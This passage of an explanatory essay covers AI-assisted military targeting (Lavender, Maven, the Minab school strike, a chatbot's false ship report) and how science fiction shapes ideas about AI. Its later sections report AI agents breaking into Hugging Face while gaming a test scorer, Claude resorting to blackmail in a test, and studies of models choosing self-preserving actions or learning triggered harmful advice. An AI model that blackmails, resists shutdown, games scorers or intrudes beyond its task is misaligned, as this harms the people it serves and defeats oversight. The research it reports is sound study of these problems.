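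The result on wrong advice is encouraging, and training may explain it. But the survey of the public dates from 2022, and the cadets were answering questions for a little course credit, not making decisions in combat. Neither experiment used a working AI system. Participants saw a recommendation labeled "AI", whereas a current language model can give reasons and answer objections, which could make its mistakes easier or harder to spot.

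The experiments also gave participants an advantage that officers often lack, because they had to form their own opinion before they saw the machine's advice. An officer who receives a finished list of targets sees the machine's answer first.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Israel's Lavender system produced a list of suspects by scoring people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects. According to an extract on Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the list and did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the target was male.

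The Israeli military disputes this and says the system only advises people, who make the decisions. A column in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024) gives both accounts and reports +972's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required.

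If Abraham's source is right, the reviewers had neither the time nor the information to control anything. With a 10% error rate, a list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes. Checking that each target is male would remove any women among them, but not a man who shared a militant's name.

If the later account is right, people made the important decision when they chose how certain the system had to be. An officer reviewing one name could not change that choice. This resembles the case of the commander who sets a threshold for attacking convoys and lets software apply it, except that here someone still approves each attack.

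### A thousand targets in a day

The time available to review each target depends on staffing. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets, and *n* teams working in parallel would have had *n* times as long.

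| Teams working at once | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 4 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 83 | 2 hours |

In all four rows a person approves every target, so a rule that requires only human approval permits all four. At 20 seconds per target, one team could approve the whole list in about five and a half hours.

This calculation doesn't show how long anyone actually spent reviewing targets, because planners choose many of them before a war starts and the number of people who reviewed these is not public. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarising a Bloomberg report, gives some indication. People familiar with a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that preparing proposed target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts. They said much of this work took minutes before the attack on Iran, with the help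 of the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources.

The main attraction of such software is that it saves staff as well as time. Kahn and colleagues note that with Maven, the XVIII Airborne Corps' team of 20 matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Much of that saving probably came from clerical work that can be cut without harm. But if an army also cuts the people who check the software's advice, each approval becomes a weaker safeguard, even though the policy on human control has not changed.

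### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry put the number of children killed at about 120. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead in all and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council.

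The site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images from 2017 showed walls separating it from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

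Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for ways to avoid harming civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no public reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school.

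All of these statements could be true. Maven may have worked as Palantir intended, and a person may have approved the strike, while nobody checked whether the barracks had become a school. By the officials' account, this was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because participants always had advice when they reconsidered an answer.

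Having 29 minutes instead of 86 seconds would have helped a reviewer who used the extra time to look at a recent photograph, but not one who checked only the database, which would have given the same wrong answer.

The evidence about AI's part in the strike remains incomplete. The military began an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that a related intelligence review had been delayed. The New Indian Express notes that the accounts published in September came from unnamed officials and that the Pentagon had not released the full investigation by then.

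Outdated records can also lead to deaths without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director told Congress that its databases listed the embassy in the wrong place, and that one officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the attack. (China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.) So even without Maven, careful people might not have saved the school, but software that makes targeting faster also leaves less time for anyone to hear such doubts.

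### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In another incident during the Iran war, somebody did check. CNN revealed that an intelligence report that spring had claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The American military prepared to board the ship.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts what four unnamed sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials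 examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion, and stopped the operation.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though China might have responded to a boarding only with protests. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, answered its questions.

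The analyst had the original intelligence and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. But the report looked like any other, so the commanders who received it had no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot. Each of them could have said no, but they thought they were relying on a colleague's analysis. Labelling the parts that AI had written would have given them a reason to ask questions.

The officials who stopped the operation had the authority to refuse and enough time to use it. A ship takes days to cross a sea, and the military can watch it in the meantime. A missile aimed at one building on a list of 1,000 leaves far fewer chances to reconsider. The check also came very late, and it is unclear whether it was routine or lucky. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that officials and analysts told CNN that no single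 set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and that one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere.

### The person who takes the blame

When a mistake does get through, the person who approved it is the easiest one to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its reputation.

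John Naughton's column on Memex lists some of her examples, including the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car. In 2018 the car was driving itself in Arizona when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

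The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene, which people do badly. The analyst who trusted the chatbot was in a similar position. The job required both checking and working quickly, and some intelligence officials told CNN that adopting AI was adding to the pressure for speed.

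Elish's idea complicates the argument that command will stay human because a court can try an officer. The threat of punishment can make officers check a machine's advice only if they are able to check it. An officer with 86 seconds and one database can't investigate a target, however much they fear a court martial. The officer could refuse to approve anything doubtful, but hundreds of refusals would hold up the operation, and commanders may replace someone who keeps causing delays. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, the procedure also discourages refusal. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants would cause mistakes even if the operators had no bias.

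A commander who has the authority and takes the blame but cannot check the machine's advice may make automation easier to introduce. The public hears that a person is responsible, and the manufacturer can point out that a person had the final say.

### Giving reviewers something to work with

Human approval can still be useful. An official's doubts stopped the boarding, much as Petrov's kept a false alarm from going further in 1983. Most cadets ignored wrong advice even when they had only seconds to look at an aircraft. People are most useful as a check when they have information that the machine lacks.

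Some remedies don't require AI. If the analyst's note from 2019 had reached the main targeting database, planners might have removed the school from the list years before the war.

Software can also direct people's attention to the cases that need it. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but their number and seriousness are not public.

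In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and such a feature flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 correct ones. A single team that reviews only the 67 flagged targets could spend more than 21 minutes on each, instead of 86 seconds on each of the 1,000. But nobody would review the other 933, two of which are wrong.

The gain also depends on where the software gets its information. A check against new satellite images could have flagged the school, but a check against the same outdated database would have found nothing inconsistent.

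## How films and novels shape what people expect of AI

Few people will ever review a list of targets or test an AI agent, so most get their picture of a machine out of control from films and novels. Researchers have found little evidence that this picture frightens the public, though critics of AI warnings often assume it does. There is better evidence that stories affect the behaviour of AI models, because the text the models learn from includes those stories.

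### From *Erewhon* to Skynet

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. One of their scholars had persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than humans and would one day rule them. He argued that machines could gain power by being useful rather than by revolting, since many people already spent their lives tending them and humanity would die out in six weeks without any. Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

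Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory mass-produces artificial workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. After a scientist makes some of them more like people, they rebel and kill every human except one.

Later stories put a computer in charge of something dangerous. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles.

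| Story | The machine | How it changes | Its motive | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* (1872) | All machines | Slow evolution | None needed | People destroy the machines first |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Mass-produced robots | A scientist alters them | Resentment of their masters | A war that almost nobody survives |
| *2001* (1968) | One computer | The film leaves this open | Protecting itself and its mission | It kills all but one of the crew |
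| *Colossus* (1970) | Two computers that join up | Soon after people switch it on | Preventing war by ruling | People have to obey |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | One network | Suddenly | Fear of people | Nuclear war and years of fighting |

Someone who says "Terminator" in an argument about AI usually means a story in which a single machine suddenly wakes up, hates people and fights an open war against them. None of these stories has all of those features, not even Terminator, in which Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off.

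Researchers have also influenced films. The statistician I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 about machines far more intelligent than people, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. So when a researcher's warning resembles a film, the idea may have started with researchers.

People who now fear losing control of AI describe something unlike the usual film, in which a single machine wakes up. Companies run many copies of a model at once. El Universal's *¿Qué Skynet nos tocará?* reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave the others hundreds of instructions although nobody had programmed it to lead. The danger also doesn't require a machine to wake up. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that AI's abilities develop so unevenly that there may never be a moment when it reaches human-level intelligence.

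Russell's coffee robot doesn't hate anyone, and a system that expected people to fight back would do better to hide its intentions until it could win. Gradual disempowerment involves no fight. Butler's story is the oldest of these and the least suited to film, but it comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment.

VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* makes a related complaint, that films treat AI as a single being that judges humanity for itself, when people can build AI for almost any purpose. Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, told Stone that he doesn't find an AI takeover plausible "in the slightest". He thinks people who predict one are unconsciously describing Silicon Valley start-ups, which pursue growth above all else. That may explain why the idea of a takeover appeals to technologists. But a company with those values could also pass them on to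 its AI agents, by rewarding them for results without looking closely at how they got them.

### Testing the effect on the public

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons. According to their summary for Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and asked which popular science fiction films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do, made a difference.

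Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but that is only a correlation. The films may have turned them against the weapons, or people who already worried about technology may have enjoyed films about it. The effect of question order is better evidence of cause because Young and Carpenter assigned the order themselves. Answering the film questions first increased opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

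This is good evidence that campaigners don't create public fear by saying "killer robots". Carpenter had also found in an earlier analysis that the name did not change support for a ban, though it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. But reminding people of films they have seen doesn't show what they would think if they had never seen any. Nearly every adult in America has come across the Terminator, so researchers have no unexposed group to compare them with.

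Other research has produced mixed results. Some American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI, perhaps because an interest in technology leads them to both. In another experiment, pictures of menacing film robots did not affect support for AI by themselves, though pictures could matter when combined with text. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effect on the public depends heavily on context.

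*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from Britain's Royal Society, warned that popular stories exaggerate both hopes and fears about AI, focus too much on humanlike robots, and could mislead public debate and regulation. The report drew on workshops with experts and did not measure whether the stories had these effects.

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Participants saw eight statements about what AI might do, one of which the survey classed as an "uprising". Of the participants, 44% had heard this idea before, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. About 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely.

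The statement behind those figures was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It doesn't mention a revolt, and someone worried about depending on computers could agree with it, so the figures don't prove that the films have frightened people. More people (51%) were concerned about relying too much on machines and replacing humans in jobs and relationships.

The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and some just wrote "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This doesn't rule out an influence, because people can absorb an idea from a film without naming the film. The mentions of robots may reflect that influence, since films usually give AI a body. Cave and colleagues worry that such portrayals could draw attention to armed robots and away from biased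 software. The survey predates ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI to compare with the films.

### Films that presidents watched

A film can matter a great deal if someone powerful watches it. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war by playing what he thinks is a game. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that President Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, at a meeting about nuclear weapons, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

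In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, to protect government computers and communications. The film WarGames almost certainly helped, because it led him to ask a question that his own officials had not got him to ask. But the computers really were vulnerable to intruders, and experts had known this since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the screenwriters. The directive covered keeping intruders out of computers, but it did not address the other half of the film's plot, which was whether a computer should control the missiles.

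Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. When Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't already worried, the film had given him plenty more to worry about.

The film can't have started Biden's AI policy. His administration had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022 and called in the heads of the leading companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard what voice cloning could do. The film may have made Biden more determined, but nobody can tell how much, and Reed, as an aide talking to a reporter, had a reason to embellish the story.

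General Selva's "Terminator conundrum" is even weaker evidence. According to Kellman and Bahr, he imagined a machine "like a Terminator" that had "no conscience" about what happened on the battlefield. But the Pentagon had issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, four years before he used the phrase. He took a memorable name from the film for a problem his department was already dealing with. In 2017 he told senators that he didn't think it was reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives, an opinion he could have held without seeing the film.

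### "Skynet Day"

A film can also provide the words for a real event. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and people online began to call the next day "Skynet Day". The break-in had ended nine days earlier, so the name marks the day the public became alarmed. The name spread well beyond America. HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* (2026) asked Romanians whether Skynet Day had come without their noticing.

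The comparison made a complicated incident easy to grasp, but it could also mislead. CommentCaMarche's *Des IA d'OpenAI ont lancé une cyberattaque hors de tout contrôle humain* (2026) opens with Skynet, which decides on war without any human instruction, then describes the attack by OpenAI's agents as free of human instruction too. The agents had chosen to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had set them a hacking test. Skynet's story doesn't include a company that runs a careless test, so readers who rely on it may blame the AI and overlook the company's role.

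The Skynet nickname also gave sceptics an easy claim to reject. Cal Newport was right that Skynet wasn't about to gain sentience, but the agents had broken into another company without being sentient. Kellman and Bahr, who reported the nickname, cautioned that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

Journalists have also applied the Skynet label to older programmes. Gizmodo described the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative as a first attempt to build Skynet. The research programme began in 1983, the year before *The Terminator* was released, and its main projects were a self-driving vehicle and software to assist pilots and naval commanders. Those projects are worth arguing about, but calling them Skynet makes it harder to see which decisions the Pentagon wanted to automate.

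James Cameron takes the danger seriously. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that the biggest danger was turning AI into weapons, because "you have no ability to de-escalate." In a 2024 video he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". In a 2025 interview with *Rolling Stone*, he worried that decisions in war would come too fast for people. He hoped a human would stay in the loop, but added that human mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war.

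James Cameron, who invented Skynet for *The Terminator*, worries mainly that people will hand weapons to machines in an arms race, a part of the film's story that most people forget. He isn't hostile to AI in general, and he joined the board of the AI company Stability in 2024. His opinion is not evidence about what machines will do, and he didn't write the film as a forecast. Kellman and Bahr repeat the legend that it began with a dream he had while ill with a fever.

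### Stories in the training text

If most of the AIs in a language model's training text are villains, the model might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Melanie Mitchell told Stone that models that do unethical things in tests may be playing the part of a rogue AI from science fiction. She doubted this was much comfort, since the result for people would be the same.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most of the text about AI, including passages about film villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

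They then gave each model more than 4,000 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. In each scenario, one action was bad but would help an AI gain something, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions similar to the invented documents | Other questions |
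|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first and third models were close to random guessing, which would pick the bad action 50% of the time. The extra stories about bad AI made little difference, but the extra stories about good AI made a very large difference, even on questions about situations those stories didn't cover.

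Most of that benefit remained after all four models went through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct it. When they added the bad examples nearer the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

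The experiment shows that what a model learns about AI can affect its choices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included film plots and science fiction, but also news articles, lectures and research papers. The filter removed researchers' warnings about AI along with the stories, so the warnings could have contributed to the effect. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and they had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than running a company's email for a day.

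Anthropic has studied a larger model in a more realistic test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail at the invented company. They mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned earlier when it faced an unfamiliar situation, and treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story. Its expectations of how an AI behaves in such a story "most likely" came from science fiction.

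Consistent with this explanation, they found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the test wasn't named Claude, as if it no longer had to play the character that Anthropic had trained. They also trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

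But a remedy can work without revealing the cause. In one comparison, the most efficient training material was chats in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, rather than fiction. Nobody has taken the science fiction out of a large model's training text and checked whether the blackmail goes away. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports that Anthropic said on X it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description includes more than fiction, and it is worded more confidently than the research behind it.

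Stories that aren't about AI can also affect how a model behaves. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person gave good advice until somebody insulted them, then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained on 6,000 harmless stories gave harmful advice in about 1% of the conversations with insults.

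The same researchers found that models pick up more from characters who resemble them. In one test, the stories had helpful characters who talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters who talked about crows. After training on these stories, the assistant mostly talked about bees. If this holds for ordinary training text, Skynet may be a less harmful example than HAL, who is calm, polite and good at his job until he starts killing the crew. This is speculation, because a few thousand stories at the end of training affect a model much more than the same stories scattered through a large body of text.

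Fiction can't explain all the bad behaviour of recent models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not a familiar film plot, and better stories would not have corrected the habits they had learned in training.

### Too afraid, or too quick to dismiss it

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked at how people use films when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT appeared. None was studying science or engineering, and 45 didn't like science fiction.

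When Vicsek and Pinter asked students to describe a very bad future, many thought first of *The Terminator*. One said the film had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted. The good futures the students described were much vaguer and often amounted to a smart home or a robot that washes the dishes.

The students could imagine a robot war without expecting one. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said it exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and talked more about issues such as jobs and misinformation. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but their answers help explain why Young and Carpenter found so little effect, since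 people can know a story well without believing it.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that fiction draws attention to the wrong danger more than the claim that it makes the public too afraid of AI, which has little support. People readily picture a war against robots, but they have no similar picture of an officer approving a list of names too quickly, or of a bank that can no longer switch off its software. They could miss both dangers if they are watching for a machine to become conscious.

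Fiction may also make people too quick to dismiss the subject. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots. A few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. Putting the danger two centuries away has a similar effect, since hardly anyone prepares for something that far off. Officials and experts who mock a warning by saying "Skynet" are relying on people to dismiss it because it sounds like a film.

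This last effect is plausible, but researchers have tested it much less than the effect on fear. They could give people the same account of the July break-in, with and without the word "Skynet", and ask how seriously readers take it and whether they blame OpenAI or its models.
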